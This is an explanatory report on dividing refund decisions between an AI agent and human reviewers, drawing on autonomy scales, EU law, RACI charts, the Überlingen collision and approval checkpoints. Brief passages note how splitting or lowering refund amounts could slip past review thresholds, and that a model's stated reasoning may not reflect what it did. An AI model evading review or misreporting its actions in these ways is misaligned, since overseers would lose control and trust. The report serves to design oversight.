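4. An *approver* steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs sign-off on a consequential action.
5. An *observer* can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

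"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" treats the level as a design choice and describes one agent, with the same model and tools, handling the same research request at all five levels. At level 3 the agent might ask what the user wants from the final report, while at level 4 it picks a format and asks the user only to confirm it. A very capable agent can work at level 1, and a weak one can work at level 5 if its task is simple enough.

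Cuneo and colleagues base their scale on what the organization has authorized the agent to do. At level 0 the agent finds and summarizes information, at level 1 it recommends, and at level 2 it acts after a person approves each consequential action. At level 3 it carries out a defined class of actions without individual approval and escalates at set boundaries. At level 4 it coordinates broader work under supervision. They distinguish permission from capability, and an organization may authorize less than the agent could do. Before launch, the organization needs three things, none of which establishes the others: evidence that the system works, permission under law, contract and policy, and an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk.

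The two scales are difficult to convert. The table places some possible refund arrangements on each, counting the reviewer as the user.

| Arrangement | Feng and colleagues | Cuneo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer handles the request and asks the agent to find the order | 1, operator | 0, assist |
| The agent prepares each refund and a reviewer approves it | 4, approver | 2, act with approval |
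| The agent pays refunds under £50 and escalates the rest | 4, approver | 3, bounded autonomous |
| The agent runs by itself and staff can only switch it off | 5, observer | No equivalent, since even level 4 keeps supervision and limits |

One scale puts the second and third arrangements at the same level, although the reviewer sees every refund in one and very few in the other, and no distinction matters more for this retailer. The names of roles can also mislead. In the roles from Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the user, whom the agent consults while it leads the work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets these roles beside a scale with nearly the reverse meaning, in which the AI is the consultant and takes part only when a person calls on it. "Level 2" or "consultant" in a contract therefore means little unless the contract names the scale.

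Counting the reviewer as the user is also a problem, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in the refund case is the customer. User approval works well for Dayos's password resets, because the employee who asked can tell whether the new password works and gains nothing from a wrong answer. It works poorly for refunds, because a customer gains from approving one that the retailer doesn't owe.

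Feng and colleagues suggest a test that fits the retailer's problem well. They propose testing an agent alone and, if it misses a target, adding a little more human involvement each round until it succeeds. If the retailer wanted 99% of decisions to be right, the invented agent would fail alone at 97.5% and pass with review at 99.5%. The test shows how much help the agent needs, but not how much freedom it should have.

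An organization can use a scale to decide how much scrutiny an agent gets before launch. IMDA describes how the drug company MSD does this with its own five levels. Agents at the lower levels go through a light process, while the highest levels require software that enforces policy as the agent runs. Someone still has to judge which level fits an agent. Cuneo and colleagues state that a risk score does not mechanically determine the level in their method, and that they have not yet tested the method in practice. Their only example is a fictional bank, where the assistant may look up accounts freely but needs the client's approval for each payment.

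### Legal limits

An organization is not free to hand some decisions to an agent, however well the agent performs. If the retailer has customers in the European Union, it has to consider two laws.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must still be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

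Refusing £20 for a mug probably doesn't affect anyone significantly enough for the article to apply, although a customer with a statutory right to the money might argue that the refusal has a legal effect. Closing a customer's account on suspicion of fraud comes much closer to that threshold. Because of the word "solely", adding a reviewer can also take a decision outside the article, but only if the reviewer has real influence over the result. The retailer can avoid most of this uncertainty by letting any customer ask for a person, a request its inventory already lists as a trigger for escalation.

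The article may change. EDRi, a digital rights campaign group, objects in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) to a proposal under which the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text left this change out.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems for high-risk uses, which include sorting job applicants' CVs and scoring people for credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, staying alert to over-reliance, overriding the output and stopping the system. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The articles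 require someone to be able to intervene but generally don't require a person to approve each decision, so they are compatible with several of the arrangements on the scales above.

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment came into force six days earlier, on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates for the high-risk rules:

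- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, education and access to essential services
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, notes that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines and that only one of the standards had appeared by then. Articles 14 and 26 therefore don't yet apply to a company that uses an agent to reject job applicants, but the company must still comply with Article 22 of the GDPR.

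Refunds are not among the high-risk uses, so the retailer is fairly free to choose whether the agent, a person or both decide them. It would have much less choice if it later used the same agent to decide which customers could buy on credit.

### Should high-stakes decisions stay with people?

Many organizations keep their most serious decisions with people on principle. At Bank of Singapore, part of the OCBC group, agents read clients' tax records and company reports and draft a memo on the source of each client's wealth. IMDA reports that the agents have no authority to make decisions and that designated staff give every final approval. Dayos keeps its agent away from security changes, and One New Zealand's staff make the decisions about balancing its network. The usual reasons are that mistakes are expensive and that leaving people out makes it hard to say who is accountable. Feng and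 colleagues give both reasons when they recommend level 1 for high-stakes expert work.

The opposing view is that whoever decides better should decide, and that this matters most when the stakes are high. Feng and colleagues also offer an argument for this view, which is that if the information is too complex for the user to follow, involving the user may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. They give no measurements to support it. One New Zealand similarly judged that human replies would not necessarily improve its service, but its judgement concerns fairly ordinary customer requests.

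A 2026 simulation in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* used the beer distribution game, in which the companies in a supply chain order stock from one another. Greater autonomy was only weakly linked to a company's costs, and the direction of the link depended on the company's position in the chain. Companies towards the factory end benefited from more autonomous agents, while those towards the customer end did worse. Since the effect reversed within a single game, a general rule in favour of either people or agents looks doubtful.

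In the cost formula, high stakes mean a large *L*, which multiplies the difference between the agent's error rate and the rate after review. Higher stakes strengthen the case for review if it prevents errors, but make it more harmful if it adds them. So the stakes cannot settle who should decide until someone has measured both error rates. The Bank of Singapore, Dayos and One New Zealand accounts describe what companies chose, but do not compare people and agents on the same decisions. The retailer can make that comparison by giving its staff and the agent the same past requests, and having a panel that has seen neither set of answers decide the right answer to each.

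An accountable person can let an agent decide if they have the information and authority to correct it, so accountability is not always a reason for a person to make the decision. The chief financial officer of One New Zealand, for example, is accountable for the company's reconciliation agent but does not settle each item it handles.

The case for having a person decide is much stronger when nobody can get a reliable error rate. This happens when reasonable people disagree about the right answer, as with the widow's request, or when serious cases are too rare to count. It also happens with fraud, because fraudsters change their methods once they learn what the agent lets through, so last month's error rate is a poor guide to next month's. The comparison behind the second view can't be made in these situations, and the cautious choice is a person who can stop and ask.

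On this reasoning, the retailer might assign its ten classes as follows.

| Decision class | Who decides | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Requests under £50 | Agent | Reviewing each one costs more than it saves |
| Requests of £50 up to £150 | Shared | Some review pays, but the team cannot check them all |
| Requests of £150 to £500 | Shared | Review pays and the team has time for it |
| Requests above £500 or flagged for fraud | Person | Losses are large and fraudsters adapt |
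| Exceptions and unclear policy | Person | There is no agreed answer against which to measure errors |
| Retries | Agent, after confirming that no payment went through | The payment record settles the question |
| Cumulative totals | Person | A mistake here repeats across many cases |
| Escalation | Shared, since either may escalate | A needless referral costs little |
| Pausing and restarting | Shared: either may pause, only a person may restart | A faulty agent is a poor judge of its own faults |
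| Changes to the agent | Person | One change affects hundreds of requests |

The retailer should expect to revise these choices as its measurements change. Dayos plans to reconsider its third tier as safeguards improve, and One New Zealand has gradually automated more of its network management. If a new model cut the refund agent's error rate to 1%, with 0.5% still wrong after review, the £50 threshold would rise to £200, and many of the requests that reviewers now check would no longer be worth checking.

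## Writing the assignment down in a RACI chart

After choosing who decides each class of refund, the retailer has to record the choice in a form that reviewers, engineers and suppliers can all use. The most common tool is a RACI chart, which has a row for each activity, a column for each person or team, and one of four letters where they meet. The chart can include an agent fairly easily, but the retailer will have to add a separate letter for whoever makes the decision and a place for amounts such as £50, because the standard chart has neither.

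### Where the letters come from

*Responsibility Charting in Corrections*, written by Gilmore and Nelson in the late 1970s, traces the format to a 1954 article by Alfred Larke. It describes a version that the Wharton business school taught to senior prison officials. Some of that version's letters had different meanings from the ones they usually have now.

| Letter | Wharton version | Common use today |
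|---|---|---|
| R | Takes the initiative, develops the options and perhaps recommends one | Does the work |
| A | *Approves* or vetoes the decision, or picks from the options | Is *accountable* for the result and, in some versions, makes the decision |
| C | Gives a view beforehand but has no veto | Much the same |
| I | Hears about the decision afterwards | Much the same |

The change in what the A means causes trouble in a case like the £300 coat. Under the Wharton definition, the A belongs to the reviewer who approves the refund, but today it would usually go to the head of customer service, who answers for refunds of that size. Greer, Jordan and Sytch (2026), in *What Companies Get Wrong About Decision Rights*, asked 30 partners at a consultancy that had used RACI for years which role had the final say. Half chose the accountable person and half the responsible person. One partner said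 the two words translate to the same word in their language. The retailer should therefore print its definitions on the chart.

The best-known rule is that each row has exactly one A. Gilmore and Nelson warn that when many people sign off, it becomes easy to shift the blame, and Greer and colleagues add that it invites power struggles and delay. When two people both claim the A, the row is often too broad. At a medical technology company that Greer and colleagues advised, the chief executive, the head of human resources and the business unit leaders each believed they owned decisions about staff numbers. The dispute ended when they split the subject into several decisions. For example, the finance chief approved the annual budget, and unit leaders filled the posts within it.

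Every row also needs an R, according to UCSF's *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)*, a guide from a university project office. The guide discourages a second R and suggests a lower-case "r" instead.

Gilmore and Nelson consider the discussion that produces the chart more useful than the chart itself. In 1976 the Michigan Department of Corrections divided its field services into regions, and its managers then each voted on who should do what in 35 decisions. Ten managers wanted the central office to approve leases, although the reorganization was supposed to give the regions such decisions. After discussion, the group agreed that the central office did not even need to be informed of leases. Gilmore and Nelson compare the result to a fixed-term contract. An AI agent cannot join this negotiation, so staff have to write its side of the contract into its instructions and permissions.

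Two variants separate recommending from deciding more clearly:

- **DACI** distinguishes the person who drives a decision from the person who approves it, as Invensis Learning's *RACI vs DACI* explains.
- **RAPID**, in Bain & Company's *RAPID® Decision Making*, has one recommender and ideally one decider, with separate roles for those who must agree, give input or carry out the decision.

Either would suit an agent that proposes refunds for a reviewer to approve. Invensis Learning considers RACI less precise than DACI for major decisions and better suited to organizing work. But in blaylockadvising's *Using RACI to Clarify Authority in Organizations*, two consultants who learned RACI from Gilmore recall that he taught it as a way to clarify authority. The retailer can keep the familiar RACI letters and add a D for "decides" from RAPID.

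### Giving the agent a column

*HADA* (Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta, 2025) presents a system in which staff and customers use agents to question or change a bank's automated loan decisions. The paper's RACI chart covers eight activities and includes a column for the system itself. Four of the rows are below, without the columns for the audit manager and the ethics manager.

| Activity | Chief credit officer | Business manager | Data scientist | Customer | System |
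|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizing the loan model | I | C | A, R | | I |
| Approving its deployment | I | A, R | C | | C |
| Individual loan decision | | A | | C | R |
| Creating work assignments (tickets) | I | C | C | I | A, R |

In the chart, the system makes each loan decision and the business manager is accountable for it. This is reasonable because the manager also approves each version of the model before the bank uses it. However, the paper's list of privileges gives final sign-off on deployments to the chief credit officer, whom the chart lists only as someone to be informed. A real bank would have to settle who has final sign-off before launch. Comparing the chart with people's actual permissions is a good way to find such conflicts.

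In Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta's scripted scenario, a data scientist adds the applicant's ZIP code to the model because it reduces credit losses. ZIP codes correlate with income, but nobody objects until a customer complains. The business manager is accountable for the loan, but the cause lies in the data scientist's row of the chart.

The row for tickets is the weakest, because it makes the system accountable for its own work. Creating a ticket matters because, in the scenario, the system brings in the audit manager and then the ethics manager after a complaint. If it failed to do so, no person would have to answer for the lost complaint. Giving the A to the audit manager would fix this.

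Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta present the chart as one illustrative arrangement. They ran their design through five scripted scenarios in a test environment, so there is no evidence yet of how well this division of decisions works in a bank.

### Can an agent be Responsible?

McDaniel (2026), an adviser at the research firm Gartner, argues that software already does much of the work in the R column and that companies need to acknowledge this to redesign their workflows. McDaniel keeps the A for humans, at least for now. An AI system can do the work but cannot yet explain a compliance failure to a board of directors. McDaniel applies the same split to an outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025.

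Other guidance assigns responsibilities only to people. IMDA suggests dividing them among four groups:

- leaders, who decide what agents may be used for and which data they may reach
- product teams, who build, test and monitor them
- security teams, who set protections and look for weaknesses
- users, who follow the policies and report faults.

McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* separates the accountability of people who use an agent's output from that of people who build and tune the agent, and predicts that the two will merge when agents lead the work.

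The best argument against giving an agent an R comes from the Wharton definition, in which Gilmore and Nelson hold the R answerable for errors of omission, such as failing to act in time, as well as for bad recommendations that others follow. An agent can leave a refund request unanswered, but it cannot be held answerable for the delay. Porter and colleagues' scheme likewise implies that an agent can have tasks but not duties.

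The disagreement is therefore largely about what R means. An agent can be Responsible if R means only doing the work, but not if it includes answering for work left undone. The first meaning is better for the retailer's chart, because giving reviewers the R for 800 small refunds a day that they never see would make the chart inaccurate. But the retailer then needs another way to make sure a person notices when the agent fails to act, such as a deadline after which an unhandled request goes to the duty manager.

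Cranefield and Oren would go further and design agents that take part in accountability. Such an agent would identify what it might have to explain, keep the information needed to explain it, answer questions about its conduct and change its behaviour afterwards. They argue that a rational agent would put more effort into goals for which it could face a sanction. It could also point out circumstances beyond its control, and whoever questioned it could respond by giving it a better plan. One possible sanction is to take back some of the power the agent was given, for example by lowering the refund agent's limit from £50 to £20.

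The argument about effort assumes that the agent gives weight to sanctions. An agent built on a language model may not do so unless its developers train or program it to. The agent's account of its actions may also be wrong, as IMDA warns that the reasoning a model writes out may not faithfully explain what it did. Accountability has drawbacks for people as well. March and Olsen, whom Cranefield and Oren cite, found that people who expect to be called to account become more cautious about change and pay more attention to extraneous factors. Cranefield and Oren think rational agents should avoid this problem, though designers could build human biases into them. A refund agent with such a bias might send every awkward request to staff who are already busy.

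Cranefield and Oren propose a research programme and have no working system to evaluate. For now, the retailer can usefully have the agent record which returns terms it applied and answer questions about them. Staff should check its answers against the logs, and a person should keep the accountable (A) role.

### Rows for suppliers

A chart that covers only the retailer's own staff leaves out companies that can change how the agent behaves. IMDA describes a chain from model developers, through providers of platforms, tools and complete systems, to the organization that deploys the agent and its users. One organization can have several roles. If the retailer buys access to a model and a payment service but builds the agent itself, it is both the system provider and the deployer.

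The chart needs a row for new versions of the model and another for faults in the payment service. A supplier can be responsible (R) for work such as repairing a fault, but accountability (A) should stay inside the retailer, since IMDA holds deployers accountable for what their agents do.

The retailer's RACI chart does not bind a supplier, so each of the supplier's duties also has to be in a contract. IMDA recommends considering terms on security, performance and data protection. If the contract has gaps, the organization should reconsider whether the deployment is within its risk tolerance. Outside agents can be hard to inspect, so IMDA advises asking suppliers to disclose what their agents can do and how they handle data. It also recommends evaluating technical features such as narrowly limited access keys, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of the tools each agent has called.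 If a supplier cannot provide these, the retailer can choose another supplier, build its own system, or keep sensitive data away from the agent.

Someone also has to choose the suppliers of outside agents. McKinsey suggests that this could be a third kind of accountability, usually held by someone in central IT who checks that these agents meet the company's standards. At the retailer, the head of engineering could hold it.

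### An experiment with the Accountable label

In *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the A moves from one agent to another. Their teams consisted entirely of language models with roles such as Chair and Critic, and the software allowed at most one Accountable agent per team. The researchers assigned the label to the Chair (GLM-5.2), the Critic (a DeepSeek model) or nobody, while keeping the roles, models and style of coordination the same. They tested each version on ten questions and repeated the test three times.

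They combined the agents' work in four ways, which they call protocols. The scores below are averages over the three repeats, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Protocol | Who writes the final answer | A on Chair | A on Critic | No A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | The label plays no part | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Debate | The label plays no part | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Mixture-of-Agents | Always the Chair | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
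| LLM-Blender | The Accountable agent, or the first agent if there is none | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

The first two rows show the share of mathematics problems answered correctly. The other two show how closely the words of each answer match a reference answer on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions.

Moving the label made no real difference to voting or debate. The average scores stayed within 0.04 of each other, while single runs of effectively the same system differed by about 0.17. In LLM-Blender, moving the label from the Chair to the Critic raised the score from 0.34 to 0.42 in one set of runs and from 0.34 to 0.48 in another. The version with the label on the Critic did better in every repeat.

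The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Mixture-of-Agents was the control, because the Chair wrote the final answer wherever the label was placed. Its scores still varied by about 0.13 within each repeat, more than the 0.08 gap in the table, but in no consistent order.

In LLM-Blender, the label mattered because it determined which model wrote the answer. Giving it to the stronger model did not reliably improve the results. GLM-5.2 did slightly better than DeepSeek when each answered the HotpotQA questions alone (0.53 against 0.50), yet the team did better when DeepSeek wrote the final answer. With other models, the direction of the effect changed. Chen and colleagues conclude that testing is needed to find which model should have the label.

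The experiment does not show whether telling an agent that it is accountable would make it more careful, because voting and debate did not use the label. It also included no people. The practical lesson is that a label has no effect unless the system enforces it. If the retailer's chart names a reviewer as the decider for the £300 coat but the payment tool doesn't require the reviewer's approval, the agent will still pay.

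RACI labels can be just as ineffective among people. Greer and colleagues describe an online retailer whose managers made spreadsheets with thousands of rows, each with its own RACI. Their teams opened each spreadsheet only once.

### What the letters leave out

McKinsey's *The limits of RACI* argues that the method often makes decisions worse. Too many people believe they have a vote or a veto, nobody knows when to give their input, and people who have been given a decision often pass it back up. McKinsey recommends DARE instead, which stands for deciders, advisors, recommenders and execution stakeholders. Greer and colleagues blame the way people use tools like RACI rather than the tools themselves. McKinsey has an interest in criticizing RACI because it is promoting its own framework, but RACI's omissions matter more once an agent is involved.

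In the medical technology company's agreement on staff numbers, for example, the head of human resources could approve urgent requests for extra posts, but only above a certain seniority and not for the most senior executives. People who took part in the discussion can remember conditions like these even if the chart contains only an A, but the retailer has to write them down for the agent, which wasn't there.

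The A can also go to someone who lacks the authority or information the role requires. Greer and colleagues describe a venture capital firm that missed an investment in a start-up later worth more than $1 billion. An associate had researched the company and wanted to invest, but a senior partner dominated the discussion and in effect made the decision. The retailer's head of customer service would be in a similar position if they were accountable for refusals but couldn't see them or change the agent's instructions.

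Extra columns can repair most of this. The entries for the £300 coat are invented.

| What RACI omits | Extra column | Entry for the £300 coat |
|---|---|---|
| A clear decider | Decides (D) | A reviewer |
| Thresholds and conditions | Applies when | The amount is £150 to £500, there is no fraud flag and the returns terms are clear |
| Time limits | Deadline, and what happens next | One working day, then the duty manager decides |
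| Order of precedence | Gives way to | Exceptions, fraud flags and payment faults |
| Authority and information | What the accountable person can see and change | The head of customer service sees a weekly list of refusals, and can change the instructions or pause the agent |
| An end date | Next review | Three months after launch |

The thresholds column can save a lot of work. Blenko, Mankins and Rogers, partners at Bain & Company, point out that guidelines for recurring decisions reduce the need for sign-offs, because only cases outside the guidelines need approval. The agent's £50 threshold is one such guideline.

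IMDA suggests denying an agent's action by default when nobody is available to approve it. This is sensible for deleting a database, but a refund request that the agent has put on hold should go to someone who can decide it.

### The refund agent's chart

The retailer starts from the £50 line. Reviewers have time for only ten of the requests from £50 up to £150, and the agent decides the rest, so the retailer splits that band into two rows, each with a single decider.

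The chart below has a column for each role instead of each person, which makes a missing or duplicate name easy to spot. The retailer keeps the review dates and the accountable person's powers in a separate note so that the chart stays readable. All the entries are invented.

| Decision class | Does the work (R) | Decides (D) | Answers for it (A) | Consulted (C) or informed (I) | If time runs out |
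|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under £50 | Agent | Agent | Head of customer service | Reviewers (I) | After an hour, the duty manager decides |
| £50 up to £150, except ten requests a day | Agent | Agent | Head of customer service | Reviewers (I) | After an hour, the duty manager decides |
| £150 to £500, plus those ten requests | Agent | Reviewer | Head of customer service | None | After one working day, the duty manager decides |
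| Exceptions and unclear policy | Duty manager | Duty manager | Head of customer service | Legal team (C), reviewers (I) | After one working day, the head of customer service decides |
| Above £500 or flagged for fraud | Reviewer | Reviewer | Head of customer service | Fraud team (C), agent (C) | After two working days, the head of customer service decides |
| Payment service fault: when to resume refunds | Payment provider | Engineer on duty | Head of engineering | Duty manager (I) | Payments stay on hold and the head of engineering decides |
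| Changes to the agent's refund instructions or limits | Engineers | Head of customer service | Head of customer service | Reviewers (C), head of engineering (C) | The existing instructions stay in force |
| Moving to a new model version | Engineers | Head of engineering | Head of engineering | Model supplier (C), head of customer service (C) | The agent keeps the old version, or pauses if the supplier withdraws it |

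If a request fits more than one of the first six rows, the lowest matching row applies. The widow's £40 request therefore goes to the duty manager, provided the agent recognizes it as an exception. The retailer could make this more likely by instructing the agent to treat any mention of a death as an exception.

The head of customer service decides on changes to the refund instructions because they answer for the refunds that follow. They have to consult the reviewers, who might have noticed before the coat was refused that the extended returns period was missing. The head of engineering decides when to adopt a new model, since this depends mainly on technical tests.

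Gilmore and Nelson recommend reading a finished chart by person as well as by decision, to see whether anyone has too much to do. The head of customer service is accountable (A) for six of the eight decisions, which is manageable only if they can answer for most refunds by checking samples and weekly figures. The chart assigns the reviewers 120 requests a day, exactly as many as they can handle. If one of them is ill, about 40 requests a day will miss their deadlines, and most of these will go to the duty manager.

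## Setting the rules for shared decisions

Under the retailer's chart, the agent prepares refunds of £150 to £500 and a reviewer decides whether to approve them. If the agent proposes a refund on the £300 coat at 4 p.m. on a Friday and no reviewer opens the request, the case goes to the duty manager after one working day. The chart doesn't specify whether the agent may pay the refund in the meantime, or whether a reviewer can still approve Friday's proposal on Monday if the customer has since asked for a replacement.

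A shared decision is more likely to hide a gap than one with a single owner, because each party can reasonably expect the other to act. An engineer may leave a check out of the agent's instructions because a reviewer will see the request anyway, and the reviewer may skip the same check on the assumption that the agent has done it. Each shared class therefore needs written answers to six questions:

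- What does the reviewer see?
- What exactly does an approval cover?
- What happens if nobody answers?
- Who prevails in a disagreement?
- Who may reopen the matter?
- Who carries out the result?

It is easy to neglect deciding what to do when the parties disagree, because they usually agree. In aviation, contradictory guidance on this contributed to a collision that killed 71 people.

### The Überlingen collision

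On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby traffic and, when a collision is less than a minute away, instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the last minute before the collision. At 21:34:49 the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the instruction to climb, and the pilot in command replied, "He is guiding us down." Both aircraft descended and collided about 35 seconds after the instructions first conflicted.

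The controller did not know that his order conflicted with the TCAS instructions, because TCAS did not send them to the ground. He also missed the Boeing crew's report of their descent, partly because another aircraft called at the same moment. He repeated his order, which reassured the Tupolev's crew that they were right to descend. The pilot who twice questioned the descent had no assigned function on the flight.

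The BFU examined the rules in force at the time and found that they were incomplete and partly contradictory.

| Source of the rule | What a crew should do if TCAS and the controller conflicted |
|---|---|
| International operating procedures | Nothing specific: pilots could use their best judgement |
| International training objectives of 1997 | Follow TCAS |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | Follow TCAS, although the guide also described it as a "backup" to controllers |
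| Tupolev's operating manual | One passage gave controllers priority, while another banned manoeuvres against TCAS |
| US guidance behind the Boeing crew's training | Follow TCAS |

The right rule already existed, but only in some of these documents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, had written both the operating procedures and the training objectives. The 1997 training objectives told pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller, and ICAO (2002) quoted them in a letter to governments after the collision. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, reports that the two airlines had trained their crews to follow opposite rules.

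The lack of a clear rule on whether to follow TCAS or the controller was one cause among several. The BFU also blamed the controller's late instruction and managers who had tolerated single-controller night shifts for years. But it assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first. Without a clear rule, the crew followed the earlier instruction.

Two Japanese airliners had narrowly avoided a collision in January 2001 after a similar conflict. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes the changes that followed the two events. ICAO required airlines to cover collision avoidance in their operations manuals and rewrote its own procedures. The new text, *Operation of ACAS Equipment*, tells pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, never to manoeuvre the opposite way, and to notify the controller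 as soon as they can. Stall, windshear and ground-proximity warnings take precedence over TCAS. The text still allows pilots to use their "best judgement", wording that the BFU criticized in the earlier version. A version of TCAS published in 2008 can also reverse its instructions in more situations, which helps when one crew manoeuvres opposite to its TCAS instruction.

The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* also covers the handover of responsibility. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller stops being responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre, and becomes responsible again after acknowledging that the crew has returned, or is returning, to its cleared route.

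TCAS instructions take priority over the controller's because pilots have only seconds to act, the two aircraft's systems coordinate their instructions, and the controller may not know about them. A refund can wait a few hours and the reviewer can see what the agent proposes, so the retailer has good reason to give the reviewer the final say. The retailer's rule should still follow the form of the British one, which states whose decision prevails, requires one party to inform the other, and specifies when responsibility passes between them.

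### Five ways to share a decision

**The agent proposes and a person approves.** This suits decisions where a mistake would be serious, provided that reviewers have enough time. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, find that several large platforms let reviewers do more than approve or reject. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets them edit each tool call. Amazon Web Services offers both simple confirmation and "return of control", which lets the person change details or add information before the action goes ahead. Editing saves time if the reviewer thinks the figure for the coat should be £240 instead of £300, but nobody then checks the reviewer's figure. On all these platforms, the agent resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision.

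**The agent acts unless someone vetoes it.** This suits actions that are harmful to delay but easy to pause. The retailer could schedule its £50 to £150 refunds for six o'clock each evening, and reviewers would have to cancel any they reject before then. If nobody objects, a reviewer may have looked and agreed, or nobody may have looked. OpenAI's browsing agent Operator deals with this on sensitive sites such as email through a "watch mode", which requires a person to supervise actively.

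**The agent acts below a threshold and escalates above it.** This suits large volumes of cases that differ in something easy to measure. According to Bengio and colleagues, Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to reviewers, and other companies warned that people who see too many requests start approving them without scrutiny. The retailer has to specify which amount counts. The amount the customer requests is safer than the amount the agent proposes, because a partial refund of £149 on the £300 coat could otherwise avoid review. The retailer should also add up requests on the same order, or two requests for £149 could avoid a review that one for £298 would receive.

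**A person decides and the agent checks.** This suits large or ambiguous cases in which staff have better judgement but may overlook a duplicate payment. The agent should give its view after the person has decided, so that the person doesn't simply adopt it. The retailer also has to choose whether the check is only advice or can block the decision. The documents about TCAS conflicted on this point. For example, the check could block a payment if the order record shows an earlier refund, but serve only as advice on whether a torn lining is a fault.

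**Two people must approve.** This suits rare decisions with severe consequences. None of the retailer's classes needs it yet, but a £5,000 refund might. The second approval doubles the review time, and each approver may rely on the other to be careful, so each should decide before seeing the other's answer. Both should also read the full case, because a second approval adds little if they read only the agent's summary.

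The table gives a reasonable starting answer to the six questions for each arrangement.

| Question | Agent proposes, person approves | Agent acts unless vetoed | Agent acts below a threshold | Person decides, agent checks | Two people approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the reviewer see? | The proposal and its evidence | Planned actions and their deadlines | Full cases above the threshold, a sample below it | The full case, then the agent's objections | The full case, without the other approver's answer |
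| What does approval cover? | One action with fixed details | The listed action, unchanged | One action above the threshold, a standing permission below it | The person's own decision | The same version of one action |
| What if nobody answers? | No action, and the case goes to a named person | The agent acts at the deadline | Cases above the threshold wait and go to a named person | If the agent's check is late, the decision waits for a set time and then proceeds, marked as unchecked | No action, and a deputy replaces the missing approver |
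| Who prevails? | The person | Whoever vetoes | The person, who may also take over smaller cases | The person, unless a record settles the point | Whoever refuses, until a named manager settles it |
| Who may reopen it? | The person, or the agent if it has new facts | Whoever vetoed, or their manager | A reviewer, or the customer by complaining | The person, or their manager after a warning from the agent | Both approvers together |
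| Who carries it out? | The agent | The agent | The agent | The person | The agent or a clerk, but neither approver |

### Where the agent has to stop

An organization also has to decide when the agent must wait for a person. IMDA recommends defining significant checkpoints that require human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly auditing whether the oversight still works.

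Rajah & Tann describe how the Chinese technology company Tencent applied this idea to CodeBuddy, an agent that writes, tests and deploys software for its engineers. By default, CodeBuddy needs approval before it edits files, runs commands, makes network requests or uses external tools. It explains complex commands in plain English so that engineers know what they would do. Engineers can approve some commands in advance, but automated monitoring continues, and any command it flags as suspicious needs approval again.

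That last default is a precedence rule, because the monitor's warning overrides the engineer's earlier permission. In the retailer's case, a fraud flag on a £30 request likewise suspends the agent's authority to pay it.

CodeBuddy's checkpoints depend mainly on the type of action, but the retailer's must also depend on the amount and cover refusals as well as payments. In the £150 to £500 class, the agent should therefore stop before paying a customer or telling them their request is refused.

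### What an approval covers

After a reviewer approves a refund, the agent may receive another message from the customer, find that a card has expired, or recalculate the amount before making the payment. If the reviewer described the approved payment only as "the coat refund", the agent could treat any of the resulting payments as approved.

Cuneo and colleagues deal with this problem in their fictional bank:

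1. The client checks the payment details in the bank's own interface, so the approval doesn't depend on the assistant's description of them.
2. The approval is tied to the client, the bank entity, the account, the payee, the amount, the currency, the payment date and any conditions on its validity.
3. The payment service compares the payment with the approval and with current policy before it sends any money.
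4. If any detail has changed, the client has to approve the payment again.

Before launch, the bank must show that its system rejects a payment whose payee changed after approval. The bank must also test a connection failure that occurs after the money has left. The system should then check the payment's status instead of sending another payment, and hold any payment whose status is unclear.

Approval of a refund for the coat would cover the customer, the order, the amount and the original card. A refusal has no amount or payee, so its approval should cover the reason and the wording of the message. Otherwise a reviewer might approve a refusal because the coat shows heavy wear, and the agent might tell the customer that the returns period has expired.

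Tying an approval to every detail can also create pointless work. If a refund approved for Friday goes out on Monday because the payment service was down, few reviewers would want to look at it again. The retailer can avoid this by approving a range, such as payment by the end of the next working day. It should still tie the approval to a specific card, because a change of card is a common sign of fraud.

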